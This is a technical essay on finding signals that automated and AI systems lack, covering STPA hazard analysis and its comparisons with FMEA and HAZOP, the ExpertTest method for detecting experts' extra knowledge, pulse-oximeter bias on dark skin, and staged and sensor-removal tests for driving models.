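The hardest step is listing the facts the task requires. Reviewers can draw on STPA (a hazard-analysis method), skilled workers, a road-vehicle standard and past incidents.

### STPA and the feedback a controller needs

Nancy Leveson of MIT has developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) since 2004, and engineers use it widely in aviation, defense and the car industry. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller, which can be software or a person, acts on an internal picture of what it controls, and feedback keeps that picture up to date. The analyst names the losses to prevent, diagrams the controllers and their feedback, identifies control actions that could be unsafe, and works out what could cause each one.

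Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) lists four ways an action can be unsafe: the controller does not take it when it is needed, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. In one example, an aircraft's automatic brake does not brake as the aircraft rolls down the runway after landing. The analyst has to describe the aircraft's true state, regardless of what the brake controller registers. This makes STPA useful for a desk audit, because the true state ("the aircraft is still rolling") is a fact the controller needs.

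The handbook then gives four reasons why a controller's picture might be wrong:

- It received incorrect information, which is a sensor fault.
- It received correct information but misinterpreted or ignored it, which is a misread signal.
- The information came late or never arrived, usually another sensor fault.
- The necessary information does not exist in the design, which is a missing signal.

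The handbook also warns about sensors whose readings are correct but misleading. A wheel-speed sensor reads zero both when the aircraft has stopped and when it is sliding on locked wheels. A sliding aircraft needs the brakes eased so that the wheels can grip again, while a stopped one may need them held, so the two situations are a conflicting pair for a controller that uses only the current reading. A controller that stores the last second of readings can distinguish them, because no aircraft goes from landing speed to a standstill instantly.

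Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, gives analysts template sentences to fill in when they search for causes. The template for a missing signal is that a certain state was true but the feedback did not adequately indicate it. The analyst then asks why, first assuming that something broke and then assuming that nothing did. Thomas's example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Its touchdown sensor could respond to the vibration of the legs unfolding, and the controller could then shut off the engine in midair even though every part worked to specification. The analyst does not need to know the causes in advance, because the blanks can be put to the engineers as questions.

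Thomas names 14 projects that used the new procedure and reports that each one found previously overlooked causes. This is encouraging, but Thomas developed the method, and the result doesn't show how many causes the procedure missed. He also acknowledges that the extra rules take longer to learn.

Hazard analysis has to cover more when a system includes learned components. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) proposes DeepSTPA, which extends STPA to decisions made during development and breaks the machine-learning part into finer functions. In the paper's comparison, ordinary STPA identified only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA did, though DeepSTPA was slower and more complex. Covering development makes sense when looking for missing signals, because the omission often starts when somebody decides which data to collect.

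The work can take little staff time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers found defects after working part-time for five months. If someone had done the analysis at the start, fixing those defects would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

### Does STPA find more than failure-mode analysis?

The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which an analyst asks how each component could fail and what would happen next. FMEA has difficulty with missing signals because a sensor that nobody fitted is not on the parts list, so it has no failure modes to examine.

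Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with FMEA and with fault trees, which work backward from an accident to combinations of causes. They split 21 students into three groups. Each group analyzed a train-door controller, anti-lock brakes and the TCAS collision-warning system, using a different method for each system. On average, STPA produced 44% of the pooled safety requirements, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. STPA took longest, at 116 minutes, compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

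Each of those averages comes from only three group reports, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The STPA groups also used almost all of the two hours allowed, so they might have found more requirements with extra time. The three shares add up to exactly 100%, so either no two methods found the same requirement, which is hard to believe, or the pool counted shared requirements more than once. In the second case, the percentages compare the lengths of the lists and don't show how much of a common list each method found.

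Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found a much smaller difference. One analyst applied STPA to a car's forward-collision system and found 22 hazards. Another applied FMEA and found 21. Together they found 30 distinct hazards, with 11 on both lists, 11 found only by STPA and 8 found only by FMEA. The paper's text gives nine for STPA alone, but its hazard-by-hazard comparison has 11, probably because two of the shared STPA hazards each match two from FMEA. Because only one analyst used each method, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts.

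A comparison at a fertilizer plant favors STPA more strongly. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) describes how an expert team examined the plant with HAZOP, which considers deviations such as "no flow". The team produced 436 actions but missed the need to close a gas supply valve when one unit shut down automatically. That omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that did not know about the fire identified the problem with less than half the people and in less than half the time. The researchers also concluded that the HAZOP team had paid too little attention to missing feedback.

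However, the plant had already had an incident that the HAZOP missed, so HAZOP could not have outperformed STPA on that incident. A fairer test would include plants where HAZOP caught the problem. Leveson herself calls for more comparisons and points out that the STPA teams in many published ones were beginners.

None of these studies reports how many missing signals each method found, which is the number a reviewer would most want. The main reason to use STPA for this audit is that it includes an explicit check for absent feedback. The evidence that it finds more hazards overall is weak, and Sulaman's result is a good reason to use both methods if there is time.

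### Skilled workers, a road-vehicle standard and past incidents

Experienced workers often rely on cues that no manual mentions and that they find hard to name. When asked what information they use, they tend to give the official answer. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed an interview technique, the critical decision method, to draw out these cues. The interviewer picks one difficult case, goes through it several times, and asks at each turning point what the person noticed and what a beginner would have missed. When Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the method with neonatal intensive-care nurses in 1993, the nurses described signs of infection that the medical literature did not list.

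A reviewer can find other cues by watching the staff for a few shifts and noting everything they consult that the AI system will not receive, including phone calls, smells and glances down a corridor. Both techniques have the advantage of starting with people who already make the decision well. But experts can be wrong about their own reasoning, and a cue they trust may predict nothing. Statistical tests on past decisions can provide some evidence of whether doctors use facts that the record lacks.

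ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise without any fault. Developers start with the known limits of each sensor and algorithm and look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances on the road that would turn a limit into dangerous behavior, such as low sun for a camera. The standard divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them, and aims to shrink both hazardous groups. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting the system's use, and look for unknown ones through exploratory testing and driving.

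The standard complements STPA because it starts with the surroundings, whereas STPA starts with the controller's actions. A hospital reviewer could likewise ask when the record is at its worst, which might be on a busy night when nurses write their notes late, or with a patient who shares no language with the staff. However, a list of sensor limits starts from the sensors the vehicle has, so it is easier to think of a camera's weakness in low sun than of the absence of any sensor under the floor.

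Listing facts from past incidents takes the least imagination, and the incidents show that those facts can matter in practice. The accident and device reports described earlier can provide entries such as "someone trapped under the vehicle" or "a heart attack with a normal rhythm". Incidents involving people who did the same job without automation can provide entries too.

Analysts often draw different conclusions from the same accident. In *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, 30 expert analysts spent 180 hours applying three methods, and their analyses showed only weak to moderate agreement. An analysis made after an accident also has an unfair advantage over one made before it. *A systems theoretic application to design for the safety*, an MIT thesis about a medical diagnostic analyzer, judged an accident-analysis method from the same family as STPA more effective than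 the original failure-mode analysis, but the failure-mode analysts had no accident to learn from.

### Tracing each fact through the system

After listing the facts the task requires, the reviewer has to trace what happens to each one before the decision. In *Same World, Different Knowledge*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an audit of a system's "information interface". For each channel, the audit records the source, every component that uses it, the delay, how often it updates, and whether its errors correlate with errors elsewhere. It also distinguishes a signal that is missing after release from one that arrives only as an estimate.

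Recording every user of a channel matters because a repair can look good in isolation and still make the whole system worse. Min and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated four-rotor drone that flew past obstacles in strong wind. The drone had no wind sensor, but the model that predicted its flight path had been trained with the true wind as an input. The drone completed 65 of 100 scenes when the model received the true wind and 39 when that input was set to zero. Estimating the wind from the drone's recent motion raised the score to 67.

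The estimator needed figures for the drone's mass and thrust, which can be wrong. The researchers therefore trained a second version with deliberately inaccurate figures, so that it would depend on them less. They then tested both versions with a mass figure 10% too high and a thrust figure 10% too low:

| Where the wrong figures went | Original estimator | Retrained estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (all figures correct) | 67 | 57 |
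| The wind estimator only | 49 | 56 |
| The wind estimator and the flight predictor | 67 | 56 |

Scores are the number of scenes completed out of 100. In a test of the estimator alone, the retrained version would score about seven points higher. But if both components take their figures from the same source, both receive the error, and the retrained version scores 11 points lower.

The original estimator does well in the last row because two errors cancel. Let $a$ be the drone's actual acceleration and $a_0$ the acceleration that the wrong figures predict without wind. The estimator attributes the difference, $a - a_0$, to wind. The predictor starts from the same wrong $a_0$ and adds the wind's effect back:

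$$a_0 + (a - a_0) = a.$$

The predicted acceleration is right even though the wind estimate is wrong. Retraining made the estimator less sensitive to the figures, so it offset the predictor's error less effectively.

The equation is exact only for a simplified estimator at a single moment, and all the flights were run in one simulation. With errors in the opposite direction, neither version was clearly better. The experiment therefore shows that a preference between repairs can reverse, but not how often. Min and colleagues suggest testing a repair first with the error only in the repaired component, then with the error at the shared source. They suggest starting with the uncertain sources that feed the most components.

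Replacing a missing signal with an estimate, as the estimator does, makes the system depend on the estimate's inputs, so those inputs need the same audit.

### An example from an emergency department

Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool that reads a patient's electronic record and advises the doctor whether to discharge the patient or keep them for observation. The main harm is that a discharged patient becomes dangerously ill at home. The tool can't prevent this by recommending that everyone stay, because the department would run out of beds. The entries below are illustrative, and a real audit would take them from the hospital's own staff and systems.

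| Fact that would change the advice | What reaches the tool | Conflicting pair: same record, different advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone will be at home tonight | A next-of-kin field, which is a proxy | Two people have a concussion and a normal scan. One lives with a partner who can watch for warning signs, and the other lives alone. |
| Whether the patient can walk now | A note from arrival, hours earlier | Two 80-year-olds have fallen and have normal X-rays. One walks to the bathroom unaided, and the other cannot stand. |
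| Which medicines the patient really takes | The hospital's prescription list, which is a proxy | Two people have hit their heads. One takes a blood thinner that another clinic prescribed. |
| How well the patient is breathing now | Readings up to three hours old | Two people with asthma had the same last readings. One has become worse since. |
| Whether a second blood test shows heart damage | Nothing until a doctor signs off the result | Two people have chest pain and a normal first test. The second test is high for one of them. |

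The three hours in the fourth row are the sum of two delays, neither of which looks alarming by itself. If nurses record breathing every two hours and the tool's data feed refreshes every hour, a reading can be almost three hours old when the tool uses it.

In the last row, the tool lacks the signal, but the hospital has it because the laboratory already has the answer. The first row is similar, since a doctor can find out who is at home by asking. But a doctor who assumes the tool has already accounted for home circumstances may not ask, so the reviewer should find out what doctors believe the tool receives.

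The prescription list deserves extra attention because other software probably uses it too. If the hospital relies on a separate program to catch dangerous drug combinations, that program will miss the same blood thinner, and its approval will look like independent confirmation. Unlike the shared error in the drone example, which happened to cancel out, this one would lead both systems to the same wrong answer.

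### Facts that nobody thinks of

One objection to the audit is that nobody can list what they have not thought of. The *STPA Handbook* calls its four types of unsafe action "provably complete", but even if every unsafe action fits one of them, the analyst still has to think of the circumstances that make it unsafe. For the discharge tool, it is easy to write down "advises discharge when it is dangerous" but difficult to think of "when the patient lives alone".

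The methods can still widen the list. In one, the reviewer takes a real record, supposes that the advice based on it turned out to be disastrous, and asks staff what could have been different about the patient while the record stayed the same. This often works better than asking staff to list important facts, because people find it easier to explain a specific bad outcome.

It also helps to have several people make lists separately and then combine them. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a different risk-assessment method by comparing participants' results with an expert analysis. Individuals did poorly, but pooling their results improved the match significantly. The people making the lists should have different jobs, since a porter may notice before any doctor that a patient cannot stand.

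Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of what everyone missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same arithmetic works here. In the collision-system study by Sulaman and colleagues, STPA found 22 of the distinct hazards and FMEA found 19, with 11 in common. FMEA therefore found half of the hazards that STPA found. If it also found half of all the hazards there were, the total would be

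$$\frac{22 \times 19}{11} = 38,$$

or eight more than the two lists contained between them. This assumes that the lists are independent. Obvious hazards tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low, while two methods that look in different places overlap less, which makes it too high. The figure is still useful as a warning, since little overlap between two lists suggests that a third person would find more.

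Some facts will be missing from every list because everyone shares a false belief. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. According to Leveson, both the designers and the operators believed that the liquid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst inside it. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. The reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hot spots that formed, and the operators had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. People who thought a runaway reaction was impossible had little reason to list hot spots or the rate of temperature rise as things the operators needed to know.

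Information from outside Moerdijk might have helped, though asking the staff there for more ideas probably would not have. The new catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, without an explosion. Leveson recommends writing down the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and checking whether they still hold. A natural assumption to write down would have been that the catalyst does not react with the warming liquid, and a change in the catalyst would have been a reason to test that again.

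## Testing before release for signals the system lacks

A desk audit produces a list of suspected gaps, some of which will matter very little. Testing can show which ones change real decisions, and it sometimes reveals a gap that nobody had listed. If experts already do the job and their decisions and the outcomes are on record, the reviewer can check whether they used information that the system won't receive. If a more trustworthy measurement exists, the reviewer can compare the system with it. If a simulator or closed track makes it safe, the reviewer can stage the dangerous situation.

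### What experts know that the inputs leave out

In the 1950s the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the movies tonight, based on facts such as the professor's age and field. If the professor then breaks a leg, anyone who knows about it should ignore the formula, because it has no input for broken legs.

Meehl's 1954 book found that simple statistical rules usually predicted as well as trained clinicians or better, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes this as a robust finding that still holds. The finding is compatible with his broken-leg example, because an expert can know about a broken leg that the rule misses and still predict less accurately than the rule on ordinary nights.

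Comparing an algorithm's accuracy with an expert's won't reveal that the algorithm lacks a signal. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy model in which an outcome is the sum of two quantities, $X$ and $U$, plus noise. The algorithm receives only $X$. The expert knows both but uses them crudely, adding 1 for each positive quantity and subtracting 1 for each negative one. Ignoring the noise, suppose $X$ is 3 in two cases, while $U$ is 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other. The outcomes are 3.5 and 2.5. The algorithm predicts 3 both times and is off by 0.5. The expert predicts 2 and 0 and is off by 1.5 and 2.5, but only the expert's predictions distinguish the two cases.

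#### Swapping decisions between matching cases

Alur and colleagues designed a test, ExpertTest, that looks for this kind of extra information directly. It works as follows.

1. Find pairs of past cases in which the system's inputs would have been identical.
2. For each pair, flip a coin. On heads, swap the two decisions that the experts made, and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled record.
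4. Repeat this many times, and find how often the shuffled record has fewer errors than the real one. Break ties at random.

If the experts relied only on the recorded inputs, plus some random variation, it would be a matter of luck which patient in a matching pair got which decision. Swapping would then make no difference on average. In symbols, the test's starting assumption is

$$Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X,$$

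which means that once the inputs $X$ are known, the expert's decision $\hat{Y}$ carries no further information about the outcome $Y$. If shuffling nearly always adds errors, this assumption is probably false.

A small example shows which pairs matter. In each row, patients A and B have identical inputs, and a doctor can admit them or send them home.

| Doctor admitted | Who needed admission | Errors before the swap | Errors after |
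|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | A only | 1 | 1 |
| A only | Both | 1 | 1 |
| A only | B only | 2 | 0 |

Only the top and bottom rows affect the result. A pair counts only if the doctor treated the two patients differently and their outcomes also differed.

Suppose 100 pairs include five like the top row and one like the bottom row. A doctor who could not tell matching patients apart would have an even chance of getting each of those six pairs right. The chance of getting all six right would be 1/64, and the chance of getting exactly five right would be 6/64. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives 4/64, or about 0.06, which is suggestive but not convincing evidence that the doctor can tell the patients apart.

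#### The bleeding study

Alur and colleagues got these counts of five and one from the 100 closest pairs in a study of 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors decided whether to admit each patient. The study compared their decisions with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score with nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse, hemoglobin and whether the patient had fainted. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

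In 1,000 exactly matched pairs, 42 swaps added errors, 2 removed them, and 956 made no difference. If the doctors had been guessing within pairs, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in ten billion tries. The doctors were therefore almost certainly using information that the nine inputs did not contain.

A simple rule based on the score nevertheless did about as well as the doctors or better:

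| Rule | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Patients needing admission who got it | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The most accurate rule would be a bad choice for most hospitals because it sends home 27% of the patients who need to stay, while the doctors sent home about 1%. A fairer comparison is a rule that admits everyone who scores above 1. It sends home about 2% of the patients who need to stay, and more of those who don't than the doctors did. A hospital that considered only these figures might reasonably automate the decision, and would then lose whatever the doctors knew that the score doesn't include.

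The test doesn't show what extra information the doctors used. They may have known which patients took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score has no input for these drugs, and a patient's electronic record may not list them either. But the doctors may also have used facts that the hospital's computers already had, such as the patient's age, which the score doesn't use. Or they may have used more precise values of the score's own inputs, such as hemoglobin, which the score converts to a six-point scale. Alur and colleagues tried other ways of defining the inputs and got similar results.

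The reviewer should therefore run the test with every input the proposed system will receive, rather than the inputs of an older score. If the effect persists, a sensible next step is to pull the charts for pairs like those 42 and ask the doctors how the two patients in each pair differed.

#### When exact matches run out

The biggest practical problem is finding pairs of cases with identical inputs. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) grouped 2,893 patients by nine inputs and got 669 groups, most with only a few people. Ten more yes-or-no inputs would multiply the number of possible combinations by 1,024. In a system that reads images or free text, almost no two cases match exactly.

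ExpertTest can use near matches, but the guarantee weakens quickly. If the patients in a pair differ slightly, the fair chance of a swap may not be exactly one half. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest such discrepancy among $L$ pairs. The test's false alarm rate can then rise by as much as

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^L.$$

In the worst case, a discrepancy of only 0.001 produces an increase of about 10 percentage points for 100 pairs and 63 points for 1,000. The real increase may be much smaller, but a reviewer can't assume so.

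The 2024 study gets around the shortage by grouping patients whom a chosen kind of model cannot tell apart, even if their inputs differ. For decision trees limited to three questions, seven groups were enough, and the doctors' decisions still added information. However, a more powerful model might have found that information in the same nine inputs. Alur and colleagues also mention training one model on the inputs alone and another on the inputs plus the expert's decision, then comparing how well they predict new cases, but this test has the same weakness.

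*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Neither side was clearly better overall, but the radiologists did better than any of the algorithms on the 148 of 500 X-rays where all eight reported a collapse. One radiologist correctly cleared 43% of the healthy patients in that group, while missing 16% of the real cases. The radiologists had only the X-rays, so they couldn't have been using a signal the algorithms lacked. The algorithms misread a signal they had, and better training might fix that.

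#### When the extra knowledge changes nothing

Experts may also know something relevant that wouldn't change what anyone does. A hospital could pay for human review on the strength of a test like ExpertTest and get little for it. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, define the value of an expert's opinion by comparing two actions: the best one after hearing the opinion, and the one the system would have picked alone. Let $a_0$ be the system's choice, and let $r_a(h)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ after the expert gives opinion $h$. The value of asking is the average, over the opinions the expert might give, of

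$$\max_a r_a(h) - r_{a_0}(h).$$

Suppose a tool estimates a 60% chance that a patient needs admission, and a doctor's examination would change this to either 40% or 80%, with equal probability. If a correct admission and a correct discharge are each worth one point, the tool alone would admit the patient. At 80%, the doctor agrees. At 40%, discharge has an expected value of 0.6 against 0.4 for admission, so the examination gains 0.2 points half the time, or 0.1 on average. If a correct admission is instead worth five points, admission is the better choice whenever the chance that the patient needs it is above one in six. The doctor would then admit the patient either way, so the examination is just as informative but has no value for this decision.

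Shah and colleagues found the same pattern with real radiologists. They paired each of five radiologists with each of five conditions, using the same X-rays and model for all 25 combinations. Within each combination, they compared how much the radiologist's opinion improved the model's prediction on each X-ray with the opinion's decision value. The two were correlated (0.48 on average) when both kinds of correct answer were worth the same. When a correct negative was worth five times as much as a correct positive, the radiologist's opinion had any estimated decision value in only seven of the 25 combinations.

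A fact that doesn't change any action does not create a conflicting pair, but it could create one later if values change. For example, a hospital that runs short of beds may start to care about a distinction it used to ignore.

#### When treatment changes the outcome

Swapping decisions assumes that the outcomes would have been the same, but in medicine they often wouldn't. If two pneumonia patients have identical records, a doctor might notice that one looks dreadful and send her to intensive care, where she recovers, while the other stays on an ordinary ward and dies. In the records, the doctor would seem to have picked the wrong patient, and ExpertTest would count a very good decision as an error.

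The bleeding study reduces this problem because specialists, rather than the emergency doctors, usually decided who needed an urgent procedure, and because the researchers could check whether discharged patients came back. Many other datasets have neither safeguard.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One of the models learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Sending them home as "low risk" would have removed the care that protected them.

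The missing signal was the treatment each patient received. Caruana and colleagues list the 46 inputs in one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, and none of them records it. Adding a field for intensive care might not have been enough, because if nearly every asthmatic patient received it, the data would contain very few examples of what happens without it.

Whether this makes the model wrong depends on its use. In *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that the model suits a health insurer, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. It needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose the care. The slides list similar apparent benefits from a history of chest pain, heart disease and an obstructed airway. Caruana also advises being suspicious of sudden jumps at round-number ages, which almost always come from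 human habits or policies rather than biology.

The project's researchers found the asthma problem because one of their models consisted of readable rules. Their neural networks were more accurate, but they decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected the networks for asthma but had no good way to find other errors of the same kind. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model that shows the effect of each input as a separate graph, and it also learned that asthma lowers the risk. An expert can delete that effect or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. To redraw it, the expert has to rely on medical knowledge, because the data don't show how much higher the risk would be without intensive care.

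The same graphs also showed that the model rated patients as safer if they had no result for a blood test of kidney function, as most did not. Doctors had probably skipped the test because these patients looked well. The missing result was therefore a proxy for a doctor's impression, and it would stop working if a hospital began testing everyone.

Reviewers can show the effects a model has learned to people who know the job and ask about any that are the opposite of what they would expect. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, explains that asthmatic patients are at lower risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively." A doctor would know that immediately, but a reviewer couldn't learn it from any accuracy score on the hospital's own records.

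Past decisions have another limit. If the experts also lacked the fact, no amount of data about their decisions can supply it. Doctors relied for decades on a bedside device with this kind of gap.

### Comparing with a better measurement

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates what percentage of the hemoglobin in a person's arteries is carrying oxygen. Most healthy people are at 95% or above. Hospitals use the number to decide who needs extra oxygen, and many AI tools take it as an input.

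The clip shines red and infrared light through the finger. Hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared than hemoglobin without it, so the balance between the two colors depends on the oxygen level. Skin, bone and veins absorb light too, but the amount of arterial blood rises and falls with each heartbeat. The device therefore divides the pulsing part of each signal (AC) by the steady part (DC) and takes the ratio:

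$$R = \frac{AC_{\text{red}} / DC_{\text{red}}}{AC_{\text{infrared}} / DC_{\text{infrared}}}.$$

It then converts $R$ to a percentage with a curve that the manufacturer fitted to data from volunteers. Textbooks often approximate this curve as $110 - 25R$, so an $R$ of 0.6 gives 95% and 0.8 gives 90%.

In this simple model, skin color makes no difference. If pigment blocks half of the red light, it halves both the pulsing part and the steady part, so dividing one by the other cancels the effect. But the red light in real devices covers a narrow band of wavelengths, and melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs more at the shorter end. The light that gets through dark skin is therefore slightly redder on average. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs that redder light less strongly, which lowers $R$ and raises the displayed percentage. Pigment also weakens the signal and changes the paths that light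 takes through the finger. Researchers still disagree about how much each effect contributes.

The oximeter doesn't measure skin pigment, so two patients can produce the same $R$ and the same reading of 92% when one has a true oxygen saturation of 92% and the other is at 87% and needs oxygen. These patients are a conflicting pair for the oximeter. For an AI tool that receives the oximeter's reading, the same error counts as a sensor fault, because the tool has an input for blood oxygen and the value is wrong.

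#### What the blood samples showed

A *reference measurement* is a more trustworthy measurement, taken outside the system, that a reviewer compares with the system's inputs or outputs. For oximeters, the reference is a laboratory analysis of arterial blood, which is too slow and painful for constant monitoring but acceptable for a test.

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a comparison in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used hospital records in which a patient had an oximeter reading and a blood sample within ten minutes of each other. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, the blood sample showed less than 88% in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second set of records, from 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

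Smaller studies had reported the problem in 1990 and 2005. The hospital records already contained the pairs of measurements, but somebody had to split them by group.

The comparison used race, which is a poor proxy for skin color, and doctors take arterial blood mostly from very sick people, so the percentages don't apply to everyone who wears an oximeter. The British EXAKT study, published in the *BMJ* in 2026, instead measured skin tone with an instrument in about 900 intensive-care patients and tested five models of oximeter. Readings were roughly one percentage point higher on average for darker skin, a difference that matters for patients near a treatment threshold. A 2022 study of COVID-19 patients in *JAMA Internal Medicine* estimated that oximeter errors had led doctors to recognize late, or not at all, that some Black and Hispanic patients qualified for treatment.

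Correcting every reading by race would be a bad fix, because skin pigment explains only part of the error and individuals still vary a lot. Even in the Michigan records, the true oxygen level was 88% or higher for about 88% of the readings from Black patients in that range.

#### How the devices passed their tests

Manufacturers had been comparing oximeter readings with arterial blood measurements all along. FDA guidance from 2013 recommends testing on at least 10 healthy volunteers, including at least two with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that is more. The usual limit for a finger clip is a root-mean-square error of 3 percentage points across all volunteers.

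A device can meet that limit while doing badly on dark skin. Suppose the error is 2 points for eight volunteers and 5 points for the two with dark skin, with the same number of readings from each. The overall figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8 \times 2^2 + 2 \times 5^2}{10}} \approx 2.9,$$

which passes. The test used the right reference measurement, but it averaged away the group in which the missing signal mattered.

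In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance that would raise the minimum to 150 volunteers across a range of skin tones and have manufacturers check whether accuracy differs by skin tone. The 2013 guidance remains in place until the FDA finalizes the draft, and even final guidance is a recommendation rather than a legal requirement.

Reviewers of other systems can use the same approach whenever a better measurement exists, even if it is too expensive for daily use. They should choose one that doesn't share the system's inputs, take both measurements at nearly the same time, and split the results by each quantity the desk audit found missing. They should also count how often the error would change a decision, not just report its average size. If doctors give oxygen below 90%, a reading of 91% for a patient whose true level is 89% could delay treatment, while the same two-point error at 97%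 is harmless.

### Staging the dangerous case

When no useful records exist, a reviewer can stage the situations instead. The simplest way is to take a conflicting pair from the desk audit and test the system in both situations. For a driverless car about to leave the curb, the team could put a cat-sized dummy under the car in a randomly chosen half of the trials and record whether the car leaves in each trial.

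For software that reads only a database, the result of this test is known in advance, because the program will treat identical records alike. Staging is more useful for physical systems because their inputs are never quite identical. A sensor meant for something else might pick up the dummy, which would make the blind spot smaller than the audit suggested. The lead-up should be realistic too. If the dummy moves under the bumper in view of the cameras, the car's memory of seeing it can help, but not if the dummy is already there when the car's computer starts.

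Both halves of the pair matter. A car that never leaves the curb would pass every trial with the dummy.

#### Taking a channel away

If a company plans to remove a sensor, or wants to know how much its system depends on one, it can switch the sensor off and measure the drop in performance. The camera-cropping experiments by Huang and colleagues show how to do this well and what can go wrong.

Removing part of an image also reduces the total amount of data. To control for this, the researchers compared cropping the edges with keeping the whole view at a lower resolution, leaving the same number of pixels in both cases. Cropping shifted the driving models' planned paths 2.2 to 5.7 times as much as lowering the resolution did. This makes sense for turns, where the car's position two seconds ahead was outside a moderately cropped image almost 80% of the time.

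The choice of which outcome to measure also matters. In a driving simulator, the same moderate crop hardly changed how much of the route two models completed, so a reviewer who measured only completion would have approved it. But the share of routes with a collision rose from about 7% to 40% for one model and from zero to 20% for the other. A third model, ORION, instead drove more cautiously and got stuck on 5 of 15 routes, up from 1 of 15. A reviewer should measure the harm directly and check whether a system avoids it only by failing to finish the task.

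Other channels can sometimes make up for the loss. When the researchers blacked out a moderate part of every camera image, collisions rose for models with only forward-facing cameras but not for models with six cameras around the car. When they blacked out more, all the models failed.

A removal test can exaggerate a sensor's importance because a system trained with the sensor may respond poorly to its sudden absence. Retraining the system without the sensor helps separate this effect from the loss of information. But a retrained system also needs to be tested in motion. On the full-size van from the same study, a model fine-tuned on 2,667 local samples got better at predicting a human driver's path in recordings, but the van drifted out of its lane on both test drives with the fine-tuned model.

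#### Adding the missing fact

A reviewer can test a signal by removing it only if the system already receives it. To test a signal the system lacks, the reviewer can supply the information by hand and see whether decisions improve. The researchers in the drone experiment described earlier did this with the true wind. For the hospital discharge tool, a nurse could ask 200 patients whether anyone will be at home tonight, and the team could compare the tool's advice with and without the answer. Language models are especially easy to test this way because the tester can add a sentence to the prompt.

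A large gain from adding the missing fact is strong evidence that the signal is worth having. No gain is harder to interpret, because the fact may not matter or the system may be unable to use it. The second is likely if the system has never had such an input. A model with a fixed set of inputs has to be retrained before it can take the new fact. A separate run with an irrelevant fact of the same length or format helps check whether any extra input changes the results.

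Huang and colleagues added a wide-angle camera to their van because its factory camera had a view only 24.7 degrees wide, and the driving models needed at least 64. During a drive with a human at the wheel, they compared the paths that five models planned from each view. For every model, the two plans differed 1.1 to 2.1 times as much on turns as on straight road. With the wider view, one front-camera model then completed four of five trips on a 143-meter route. The comparison of plans shows where the narrow view affects them, but it doesn't show how many of those trips the model would have completed with the factory camera.

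#### Checking every allowed input

For some simple systems, a reviewer can check every input the system could receive, rather than just a sample. Simas did this for the small digit classifier mentioned earlier. Of the 16 image blocks, 11 were enough on held-out data, but 15 were necessary over all allowed inputs.

The held-out check compares every pair of images that the classifier labels differently and lists the blocks in which they differ. A safe selection must keep at least one block from each list, or the two images would look the same. There were 21,203 distinct lists, but any selection that kept a block from each of 19 particular lists also kept one from each of the others. Testing all 65,536 possible selections showed that the smallest safe ones had 11 blocks. There were five of these, so in ordinary handwriting some blocks can substitute for others.

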